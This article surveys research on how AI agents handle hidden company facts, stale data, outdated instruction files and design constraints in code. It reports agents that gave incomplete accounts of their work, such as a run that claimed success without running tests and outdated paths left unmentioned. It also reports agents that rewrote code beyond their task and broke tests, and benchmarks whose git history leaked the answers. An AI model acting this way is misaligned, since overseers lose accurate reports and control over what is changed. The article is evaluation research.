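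Without code, Claude Fable 5.1 answered all twelve of its runs on the call questions correctly. It also got the deal amount and the committed pipeline right every time. Its six failures were all on the roadmap and signed-proposal questions.

The 12 agents together answered those two questions correctly only once in 72 runs. (The study's abstract gives 84 attempts, but its results section gives 72, which matches two questions, 12 agents and three runs each.) The one success came from GPT-5.6 Luna on the signed proposal. Luna got nothing else right in 48 runs, so it may well have been lucky.

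The agents did worse than guessing on the signed proposal. There were three versions, so a random pick should be right about a third of the time. The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra answered in all 12 of their runs and were wrong every time. Runs by the same agent tend to repeat the same choice, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent guesses would be, but something still seems to draw the agents to the wrong document.

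The question or its key may also be flawed. When every strong agent gives a wrong answer, a builder should check whether they all give the same one and whether a reasonable person would accept it. On the roadmap question, for example, someone could argue that unfinished stories in the old project are still open. The Eon researchers can't check this because their result files record which values were correct but not the answers themselves, and they have no results from people for comparison. Sadon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving their grader both the true and the false status, so it can distinguish an agent that believed the planted messages from one that made an unrelated mistake. A hidden-fact test should store every answer and compute the obvious wrong answer alongside the key.

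### Why running code did not help

Agents did much better on the questions with stated rules when they could run code. GPT-6 Astra went from 8 correct answers to 24, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1 to 22. Many of those questions require an agent to read hundreds of records and add them up or rank them, which is slow and error-prone through individual tool calls. In Gruenbaum and colleagues' first comparison, where agents could not run code, the nine models averaged 92.6% on questions that only required filtering records, but 11.1% on rankings and 6.2% on questions about the largest or longest of something.

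On the hidden facts, GPT-6 Astra scored 13 without code and 12 with it, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 18 and 15. The results suggest that code didn't help much. They don't show that it made Claude Fable 5.1 worse, because the two programs differ in other ways, such as their limits on time and output.

This may be partly because some of these calculations are small. Once an agent knows about Dalewick's promise, it only has to look through eleven tickets. For the roadmap question, it has to count open stories for every engineer. A script can do that in seconds, but if it includes the old project's stories, it gives a precise but wrong number. The Eon researchers also point out that code lets an agent read many records but doesn't identify which ones the company relies on.

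A script could also find the evidence, for instance by printing the date of the last change in each project. But the agent would have no reason to write that script unless it already suspected that one of the projects was abandoned.

Agents that query databases directly make similar mistakes. In *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge*, Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues (2026) describe a sales table with a "brand" column that is only partly filled in, perhaps because someone added it late. The product name always starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max", so the name column is the reliable source. An agent asked for average sales by brand uses the brand column, and its query runs without errors but returns a wrong result.

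### Why agents searched least where they failed most

The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on the roadmap and signed-proposal questions than on any others. They averaged 7 to 17 calls on these two, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. The researchers think the agents read the record the question mentions, found a plausible value and stopped.

The number of tool calls is weak evidence for this by itself. A question about one project tracker may take fewer tool calls than one that requires reading through a customer's phone calls, and a single tool call that runs a script can read many records.

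GPT-6 Astra failed 23 of its 48 runs across both programs. Twelve of these failures were on the roadmap and signed-proposal questions, where it gave a wrong answer every time. Ten of the other 11 were refusals to answer. It usually refused when it had missed a remark or could not determine which of two amounts was right, but never when a document or project provided a plausible answer. Claude Fable 5.1 never refused to answer, so its runs can't be compared in this way.

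In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six search agents difficult questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and in about half or more of the wrong runs the agent never found a document that contained the answer. The agents kept searching because they had no plausible answer to report. A tester who uses long runs as a warning sign would catch many of these failures, but would probably miss an agent that counts the wrong project's stories.

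A shopping experiment gives more direct evidence of early stopping. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to buy the best product for a user in a simulated shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It did so in 90% of runs in a neutral version of the shop. When the shop promoted other products through rankings, sponsored slots and similar sales tactics, the model failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page with a product that met the basic requirements.

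The researchers also built an agent program that makes the model establish what the user wants before it starts and verify its choice before buying. In the version with sales tactics, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product in 80% of runs using this program. A similar final check might help with hidden facts, for example by requiring the agent to look for other records that could answer the question and explain why it rejected them. Nobody has tested this on Eon's questions, and it could be less effective there because no one has told the agent what makes one roadmap project more reliable than another, whereas a shopper's request specifies what makes one product better.

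### Writing the missing facts down

The Eon researchers suggest giving agents a written store of the facts employees pick up in their first weeks, such as the day the roadmap moved to a new project. They could measure the effect by running the same agents on their benchmark with and without the store, but they haven't done this yet.

Some evidence suggests that it would help. Agarwal and colleagues built a system that lets an agent attempt a few questions with known answers, finds the cause of each mistake and writes a correction such as "use the name column to find brands". It then applies the relevant corrections to the agent's queries on new questions. The largest gains in accuracy were 13.7% on BIRD and 16.9% on Spider 2.0, while just storing past attempts added less than 5%. A general description of the data was not enough either, since an agent can know that both columns contain brands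 without knowing which one to use.

Agarwal and colleagues' system needs example questions with correct queries, so somebody must already know the answers. Since many of BIRD's answer keys are wrong, the system could also learn some of the annotators' mistakes.

OpenAI's internal data agent stores corrections in a similar way. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) explain in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that the agent offers to save a correction when a user makes one. In one case, it needed a specific piece of text from the company's code to filter an experiment's data correctly. The agent also reads chats, documents and the code that produces each table. That code often shows how two similar tables differ. When an employee asked why usage of one feature had dipped in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025. The old usage records had stopped filling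 up, and a newer source had since replaced them. An agent without that information could have reported a fall in usage that never happened.

The same question can measure different skills depending on what the agent is allowed to read. If the agent has the code that moved the roadmap to a new project, the fact is no longer hidden, and the question tests whether the agent can find and use a written explanation.

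## Testing whether agents notice stale information

A written explanation helps an agent only while it stays true. If the company moves its roadmap again and nobody updates the note about it, an agent that trusts the note will count the wrong stories, much as an engineer at Amazon followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki. Staleness is awkward to test because an agent can give a wrong answer either by accurately repeating an old value or by making a mistake with the current one.

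### The freshness-error rule

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) distinguishes freshness errors from reasoning errors by checking each wrong answer against two dates. A wrong answer is a freshness error if it was true when the system retrieved the data behind it, and a reasoning error otherwise.

Suppose the shop's agent answers questions from a copy of the price list, and a manager asks what a mug costs:

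| Date | Event | True price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The mug goes on sale | $7 |
| 1 March | The price rises | $8 |
| 5 March | The system refreshes the agent's copy | $8 |
| 10 March | The price rises again | $9 |
| 15 March | The manager asks | $9 |

The correct answer is $9. An answer of $8 is a freshness error, because the mug cost $8 on 5 March. An answer of $7 is a reasoning error, even though the mug once cost $7, because the copy already showed $8.

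The grader needs the true price on every date, which ChurnBench takes from a log of all simulated changes. It also needs the date when the system last refreshed the data it used, which ChurnBench takes from the record of the run. If an answer draws on several pieces of data, the grader uses the oldest refresh date.

That last convention probably undercounts freshness errors. An agent that multiplies an old price by a current quantity can get a total that was never true, and the rule counts this as a reasoning error. An agent that reads a month-old copy also gets full marks under the rule if nothing relevant has changed.

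### Refresh schedules and the age of the data

ChurnBench simulates a company that manages software licences and keeps its data in four places:

- a warehouse with past purchases and usage
- a database of current users and licence assignments
- a slow web interface, like an outside vendor's, that accepts 60 requests a minute
- a set of contracts whose renewal terms appear only in prose

The system under test answers mostly from stored copies, which it refreshes every 1, 7 or 30 days depending on the data. Singh and colleagues expected freshness errors to increase as more time passed since the system first built these copies. They asked 180 questions with copies built one day or 28 days earlier, and with scheduled refreshing on or off.

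After one day, there were seven freshness errors either way. After 28 days, there were four with refreshing and 45 without:

| Data | Refresh interval | Errors with refreshing | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

With refreshing on, the age of the original copy hardly mattered, because the system had since replaced most of the data. Prices still caused errors because they sometimes changed within a week. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. A company should therefore decide how often to refresh each kind of data based on how often it changes.

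The ChurnBench experiment used one model, and fixed rules decided whether each question went to a stored copy or a live source. It therefore tests whether a company's systems deliver fresh data, but shows little about whether an agent would notice stale data.

### Events that silently invalidate a memory

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test noticing more directly, with 400 scenarios about personal assistants. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. Nobody says that the cycling has stopped. The researchers placed both conversations in a long chat history and asked three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total:

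- *State resolution* asks about the old fact directly, as in "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- *Premise resistance* takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan since the user rides every day.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither event and asks for something practical, such as a commute plan for this week.

In half the scenarios, the later event concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a Seattle resident sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In the other half, the later event matters only through its consequences, as the broken leg does. The table averages the two halves.

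| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered that the cycling had stopped, but it often planned the bike's maintenance anyway. CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory program, compares each new conversation with the stored memories and marks any that the conversation invalidates. This helped much more with false premises than with practical requests. All these models are now out of date. *TRACE* (2026), which adds a method for tracking which memories remain valid, reports about 90% for a Gemini model on two of three groups of the harder scenarios.

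Agents often retrieve the new information but fail to use it. LightMem, a memory program, returned the later event for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers to those questions were wrong. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on the latest value in 25 of the 55 episodes where their memory search had returned it.

Some of STALE's answer keys are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario, and the model that graded the answers agreed with people 95.8% of the time, but neither check rules out that they all shared the same assumption.

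### Old and new versions side by side

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates the effect of old evidence using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The memory stores a statement for each version of a fact. When someone asks for the current team, an ordinary similarity search ranks an outdated statement first 53% of the time, because every version matches the question about equally well.

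Murshed then compared two memory systems that each return five statements per question. For all 468 test questions, both return the same first statement, which is almost always the current one. One system overwrites old versions, while the other keeps them, so old versions fill some of the remaining four places in its results. A model then answers from all five statements.

| Model | Dates shown | Accuracy, old versions overwritten | Accuracy, old versions kept |
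|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

The old versions did a lot of damage when they were undated and almost none when they were dated. A test that checks only the first search result would give the two systems the same score.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, but in this one the model saw four numbered statements and was told that higher numbers are newer. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to 87.8% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All 50 new errors repeated the outdated value.

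Age may not be the only cause, because many of the "outdated" facts are actually true, and a model may rely on what it learned in training. For example, one question replaces Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Using invented prices for an invented shop avoids this problem.

### Whether larger models do better

The larger model did better in both experiments, but each compared only two models. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on 300 scenarios. In half of them, called the Safety suite, the prompt contains the correct answer from an authoritative source, such as a calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B. The agent's stored memory contains nothing, the correct answer, an outdated answer (Room A), or both answers. Only the memory changes, so any drop in accuracy compared with an empty memory is caused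 by the memory.

The researchers also made the outdated note look more current, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table compares the plain note with the most convincing version. Its last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which the model saw an old item and a current one, with or without their sources and dates.

| Model size (parameters) | Followed plain old note | Followed most convincing old note | Accuracy, no source or date | Accuracy, source and date shown |
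|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% |

Larger models were better at ignoring a plain, outdated note and at using accurate dates, but they were also more susceptible to misleading dates. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry produced most of this effect. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they seem to have given the date more weight than the source.

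It is debatable whether that is a mistake, because people sometimes move meetings without updating the calendar, and a later note could well be right. The calendar is the system of record in the answer key, and a fair test should give the agent some evidence of that. All four models are very small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the models that companies use.

### Outdated instructions to coding agents

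The instruction files that coding agents load also contain stale information. Ghimire and Damian traced the wrong file and folder locations in these files and found that about 44% had been correct when written, while the other 56% were wrong from the start. Rules rarely went stale. Only four of those they checked were followed at first and broken later, and most of the rules that the code already broke when they were written stayed broken. A test that uses only instructions that were once true would therefore miss many of the misleading ones.

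*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of stale instructions using three real outdated lines from open-source projects. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in 22 tasks with the line left stale, corrected or removed, while the code stayed the same. The agents made 732 runs in total.

The effect of the outdated line depended on whether the task needed it. Agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs when it was part of a test command, in 55 of 80 when it was part of a procedure, and in none of 84 when it was the location of code that the task didn't require. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, so grading only the fix would not have shown how they handled the outdated path. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, but the tool reported success. Agents mentioned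 the problem in the final report in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an outdated path, and they never corrected the file.

Without the instruction line, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs on the procedure tasks, so that line was not the only reason they looked there.

Agents can notice that an instruction file conflicts with the code and still follow the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 40 small projects built with this kind of conflict. For example, a file might ask for one way of printing messages when every module uses another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 it broke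 the project's tests. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code in such conflicts, the agents did so in 91.4% of their choices and stopped rewriting existing code.

The answer key in this experiment assumes that the file is out of date. That would be wrong for a team in the middle of a migration. One team, for example, banned a user-interface library while it was still removing it from existing code, and it wanted new code to follow the file. With the added sentence, an agent would probably keep importing the library. A fair test therefore needs to include evidence of the direction of the migration, such as several recent changes that remove the library.

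### A design recipe

A builder can separate these effects by giving an agent the same question with fresh, stale and mixed sources, each with the date visible or absent. For the mug, the old price list is from 5 March and the new one from 10 March:

| Sources | Date visible | Date absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh: new list only | $9 | $9 |
| Stale: old list only | Look up the current price, or give $8 with the date of the list | No single fair answer; record how often the agent gives $8 without reservation |
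| Mixed: both lists | $9 | $9 if other data settles it, such as this week's orders; otherwise the agent should report the conflict |

The fresh version is the control, so an agent that fails it has a problem other than stale information. If an agent passes the fresh version but fails the mixed version with dates, it had the current price and a way to identify it, but did not use them.

The mixed version should contain as much material as the fresh one, so the builder should swap the old list for an unrelated document instead of adding the list as an extra. The builder should also vary the order of the documents. When Murshed reversed the order of the retrieved statements, one search method went from 22.9 points worse than the basic search to 13.9 points better.

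An agent can pass many such tests by always choosing the newest entry. On StaleBench's simplest version, a rule that picks the latest statement naming the subject ranks a current value first for 99.6% of questions. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) checks another memory benchmark for the same weakness. To defeat this shortcut, a test could give the shop a draft price list dated 12 March that takes effect in April. False chat messages about a ticket's status serve a similar purpose.

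The correct answer to some questions should be the old value, such as the mug's price on 5 March. The grading instructions in *PACMI* (2026) allow an agent to cite an outdated memory as history and penalise it only for presenting the memory as current. Other questions should be about facts that don't change, so that an agent that looks everything up again wastes time or tool calls.

The builder should also record which source each run read and when the system last refreshed it. ChurnBench at first varied the age of its copies without accounting for scheduled refreshes, which cancelled most of the difference in age.

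### When nothing signals staleness

If the only price list says $8 and has no date, it seems unfair to blame an agent for answering $8, since a careful person might do the same. This objection applies to some of the most striking results above. Without dates, StaleBench's models had little basis for choosing between two teams. In the other half of Hu and Ramachandran's scenarios, the agent's only source is a stored memory, such as the user's usual airline. The four models followed outdated memories 92% to 100% of the time, but they had no way to tell these from correct memories, which they had to follow to do the task.

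*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use timestamps to decide when to look something up again. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up and the user later asks about it again. Each conversation has three versions with different delays before the last question, and people judged whether the assistant should check again. Without timestamps, the three versions look identical to the models, so they predictably did no better than chance (50%). With timestamps, the best model still scored below 65%, which is a fairer criticism of the models, although they are now old.

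An agent can sometimes be expected to notice that information may be stale even when it has no date. Prices, unlike birthdays, change often, so an agent using an undated price list has a reason to check the live price table if it has access. Without access, it can still say that it doesn't know how old the price is. But a test that fails every unqualified answer would encourage agents to attach a warning to everything, which would make the warnings useless.

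Builders should therefore score an agent's judgement only where the material contains a signal that the information is stale, and check that the signal is there by giving the same material to a person who doesn't know the answer. Errors without a signal still matter to the shop because customers are told the wrong price. These errors reflect the quality of the company's data, and the company can often prevent them by marking each record with the date somebody last confirmed the price. If the system instead puts today's date on an old list every time it copies the file, a model that uses dates well may trust the wrong price more.

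## Past decisions that a code base does not explain

Code rarely shows whether the reason behind it still holds. An agent can write a change that works and still undo a decision a project's developers made years ago. The project's automated tests will catch this only if somebody wrote a test for that decision.

Most coding benchmarks use those tests to grade agents. SWE-bench, the best known, gives an agent an *issue*, which is a real bug report or request from an open-source project. It then runs the project's tests on the agent's *patch*, or proposed changes. In the project itself, a developer would submit the patch as a *pull request*, which other developers review before merging it. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) paid maintainers to review agents' patches and concluded that the maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass the tests.

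### A fix that Django had already rejected

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue about duplicate results in Django, a Python framework for building websites that works with several databases. A developer added a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The patch passed every test, and the project accepted it. Developers then noticed that it mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, a database which Django supports, and reverted it.

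The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When somebody submitted a new pull request, the reviewers compared `distinct()` with two alternatives and chose `Exists()`, which only checks whether a matching row exists. The researchers later gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro. It added `distinct()` and passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

A test on PostgreSQL might have caught this mistake, but some decisions do not affect what the code returns. In another issue, new code was supposed to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. A patch that includes its own versions of these functions can return the same results, so an ordinary test can't detect the difference.

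### From review threads to constraints

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called SWE-Shield to measure whether patches respect such design constraints. They extracted the constraints from old code reviews:

1. A language model reads each review thread six comments at a time and lists the design suggestions and the reasons for them.
2. A program compares the first and final versions of the lines under discussion, and a model judges whether the developer adopted the suggestion. Rejected suggestions stay on file as possible alternatives.
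3. The program groups similar suggestions, and a model merges each group into a constraint with a problem, one or more options and the conditions under which each option applies.
4. The program links a constraint to an issue if it came up in the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, or if it closely resembles a description of that fix.
5. Two people check every link, and a third settles disagreements.

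This produced 10,885 constraints and 2,458 links to issues. After the human check, 1,787 constraints and 495 issues from six projects remained. Of these 495 issues, 236 come from SWE-bench Verified, where patches average 13 changed lines, and 259 from SWE-bench Pro, where they average 198.

Linking constraints to an issue through its fix can include constraints that reviewers first stated while reviewing that fix. Django's choice of `Exists()` is an example. The agent could not have read that review discussion, although the earlier revert could have warned it about `distinct()`. Yu and colleagues describe no step that removes constraints newer than the issue, so some of the violations they count may be failures to predict a later decision.

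### Passing tests and respecting constraints

The table gives the share of issues for each outcome. The last three columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Agent program and model | Issues from | Passed tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
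| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

(The study's text puts the highest pass rate at 75.95%, but its detailed results add up to 76.95%.)

Satisfaction rates of 33% to 50% understate how often patches met the constraints that applied to them, because patches with no applicable constraint count as failures. Among the patches with at least one applicable constraint, 43% to 57% satisfied them all. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

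Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the seven results was statistically significant. Some independence is expected, since a patch can follow a project's convention for error messages without fixing the bug.

The four models tested on the Pro issues violated 377 different constraints between them, but only 35 (9%) were violated by all four. Yu and colleagues call this a substantial shared core, but the overlap seems small and suggests that most violations depend on the model.

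The researchers also gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, but the share of its patches with a violation fell only from 37.15% to 30.80%. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, while the other models passed fewer. It's surprising that so many violations remained after the agents were given the rules. Either the agents could not apply the rules, or the grader flagged violations that weren't there.

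### The weakness of a model as judge

SWE-Shield's grader consists of three language models that vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it or falls outside it. At least two of the three agreed in 95% of cases, but this would happen in 78% of cases even if each model picked one of the three labels at random.

Comparison with people is a better check. Two experts assessed the judge's verdicts on 318 patches, and the verdicts matched human judgement 80.8% of the time. An error rate of one in five would matter a lot, because a single false violation fails a patch. SWE-Shield has an average of 3.6 constraints per issue. If all of them applied and the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each, about 17% of faultless patches would fail.

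Random errors by the judge would also make any association between passing tests and respecting constraints look weaker, so the true association may be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

The study also lacks a human baseline. Yu and colleagues found that some patches by the projects' developers break the constraints, but they don't report how many. If the same judge found that only 60% of the developers' patches satisfied the constraints, an agent's 43% would look much less alarming. METR included the original human patches in its review, and a study of design constraints should do the same.

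### Replacing the judge with tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second set of tests instead of a judge. The researchers start with a reviewer's demand in a mature Python project and keep it only if a program can check it. An agent then finds a suitable place in another project, introduces a bug there and writes the tests.

In one task, a data library accepts a type of number that it cannot store in a certain file format. According to the issue, the library should raise an explicit error. Under the constraint, the error message must also name the unsupported type. One test checks that an error occurs, and another checks that the message contains "complex128".

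Each task comes with a pair of reference patches, one that respects the constraint and one that does not. The task is valid only if the tests give these results:

| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Not required |
| With the bug added | Fail | Not required |
| Bug repaired, constraint ignored | Pass | Fail |
| Bug repaired, constraint respected | Pass | Pass |

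The third row shows that the constraint requires something beyond the repair, and the fourth shows that a patch can both make the repair and satisfy the constraint. People inspected every remaining task, and the final benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 projects.

He and colleagues ran four models with the constraint stated and again without it:

| Model | Repaired the bug, constraint stated | Repaired it and respected the constraint, stated | Repaired it and respected the constraint, not stated |
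|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

With the constraint stated, the models produced 644 working repairs, and 221 of these (34%) broke the constraint. This supports SWE-Shield's finding that agents often break rules they have read, and the result can't be explained by a lenient or confused judge. Stating the constraint also lowered the share of working repairs by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points, although each model ran only once per task and condition.

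The three stronger models respected 74% to 82% of constraints about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, the distinction that matters for the shop's blank consent column. They respected only 46% to 63% of constraints that required a repair to cover more than the reported case.

The runs without a stated constraint are closer to a test of undocumented history, but the constraint comes from a different project, so the code may contain no evidence for it. An agent that leaves the type out of the error message hasn't overlooked a past decision, because nobody on that project made one. Someone building such a test could keep the paired patches and add evidence, such as an old review thread or other error messages in the same file that name the type.

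Executable tests also can't cover every demand. He et al. excluded those about naming and formatting, and any too vague to check. A model may still have to judge these, and paired patches can show how reliable it is, since a good judge should accept the compliant patch and reject the other.

### What agents copy from existing code

When nobody states a rule, an agent has to infer one from the surrounding code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small web application for managing tasks and projects. It had six request-handling functions, three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agents had to add a fourth for tasks.

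The researchers chose six details that a programmer could write in either of two ways, such as returning a task's number as 1 or as the text "1". Both ways passed the hidden tests. The researchers tested four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. The study comprised 5,625 runs, including follow-up experiments in four open-source projects.

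When the researchers removed the six existing functions, all four agents preferred the same choice for each detail and made it in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers put the functions back, written with the opposite choices, the agents copied the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. However, the task description told them to follow the existing conventions, so the study does not show that they would do this without that instruction.

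The style the agents followed depended heavily on where the examples were. When the three task files used one style and the three project files another, the agents followed the task files in nearly every run. Sonnet's records show that it had seen the project files in all 45 runs on task numbers where those files conflicted, and that it discussed the conflict in 22.

Even among the task files, where an example appeared could matter more than how many examples there were. In one comparison, a single example in the file that lists tasks persuaded Sonnet in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other task files never did. A test builder who puts the evidence for a past decision in only one place may therefore be measuring the effect of its location. Moving the evidence between versions of the test would reveal this.

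A written rule was the most reliable way to make agents depart from the existing code. When all six functions used one style, agents without guidance never chose the other (0 of 60 runs). An example of the desired style worked in 38 of 60 runs, and a rule that explicitly took priority over existing code worked in 59. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the agents' instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs. The agent program loaded that file automatically, so this doesn't test whether agents would find the rule themselves. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly follow outdated rules in such files too.

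*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) proposes a way to collect such rules. When an expert rejects a repair that passed the tests, an operator approves the corrected result and the general rule behind it. The team adds the rule to a written policy and may keep the case as a test. In a made-up application, a program rebuilt from the written policy passed 17 of 21 new cases, compared with 14 for one based on past examples. This difference is weak evidence because it comes from a single experiment with one model.

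### When the old reason has lapsed

Copying did no harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because neither style was wrong, but in an old code base it can be essential or dangerous, depending on facts that the code does not record.

Suppose every function in the online shop that looks up a customer tries the new account number first and then the old one, and no comment explains why. An agent has to write a function for refunds. As long as forty customers still pay under their old numbers, the new function needs the second lookup too, and copying it protects them even if the agent doesn't know why it exists. But if that arrangement has ended and the shop now uses the old numbers for gift cards, the copied lookup could pay a refund onto a stranger's card.

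A test can include both situations with identical code:

| | Reason still holds | Reason has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the data | Payments arrive under old numbers every month | The last such payment was in 2025, and a gift card table now uses the numbers |
| Correct refund function | Tries both numbers | Tries only the new number |
| Agent that always copies | Passes | Fails |
| Agent that never copies | Fails | Passes |

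Only an agent that looks for the reason can pass both versions reliably.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, often deal with old decisions. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, sampled 600 review threads about memory management from 2021 to August 2026 and used language models to reconstruct and label the decisions in each thread. By their count, 60% of threads involved a choice between plausible designs, and 34% revisited a problem for which an earlier thread offered a relevant precedent.

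One patch had to clear a large block of memory before a program could use it. The kernel has a function that does this quickly and another that pauses regularly to let other work run. In April 2025, reviewers of an earlier patch discussed the same trade-off, and one suggested clearing memory in limited batches with pauses between them. Whether that solution suits the later patch depends on the size of the block and on how the kernel is set to interrupt long operations.

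Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a precedent as a hypothesis to test. Their program, DesignLore, has an agent search for past decisions about similar code and write a review plan. For each concern, the plan lists the alternatives and the conditions under which reviewers preferred one of them. The agent then checks those conditions in the current code and drops any concern that the code does not support.

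The researchers tested this on 72 sets of patches in which human reviewers had raised 79 trade-offs. DesignLore found 41% of the trade-offs, with half credit for partial matches, and 19% of its comments matched one. Sashiko, a review agent built for the kernel, scored 36% and 15%. On F1, which combines the two percentages into a score from 0 to 1, DesignLore got 0.259 and Sashiko 0.213. Comments without a match may still be correct, since the human reviewers may have missed something.

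Access to past decisions helped little by itself. The agent that DesignLore builds on scored 0.173 without any history, 0.192 with the stored decisions but without the planning and checking steps, and 0.211 with raw review emails. The full procedure raised the score to 0.259. The researchers removed planning and checking together, so it's unclear how much the checking contributed. They also don't report how often an agent applied a lapsed precedent, which a test like the one with the refund function would measure directly.

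### How repository history leaks the answer

In the kernel study, DesignLore had only emails from 2021 to 2024, while all the test patches date from 2025 or later. This cutoff kept the answers out of its data, but it also excluded the April 2025 discussion, which a human reviewer of the later patch could have read.

Code repositories have a similar problem because Git, the standard program for tracking changes, stores past versions along with the current code. A benchmark sets the project back to the version before the fix, but the stored history may still include later commits. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the non-Python projects in SWE-bench Multilingual had this flaw. An agent could take the pull request number from the task description, find the matching commit and read the fix. After the researchers removed the later commits, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus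 4.7's score fell by 8 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the same flaw in the public version of SWE-bench Pro.

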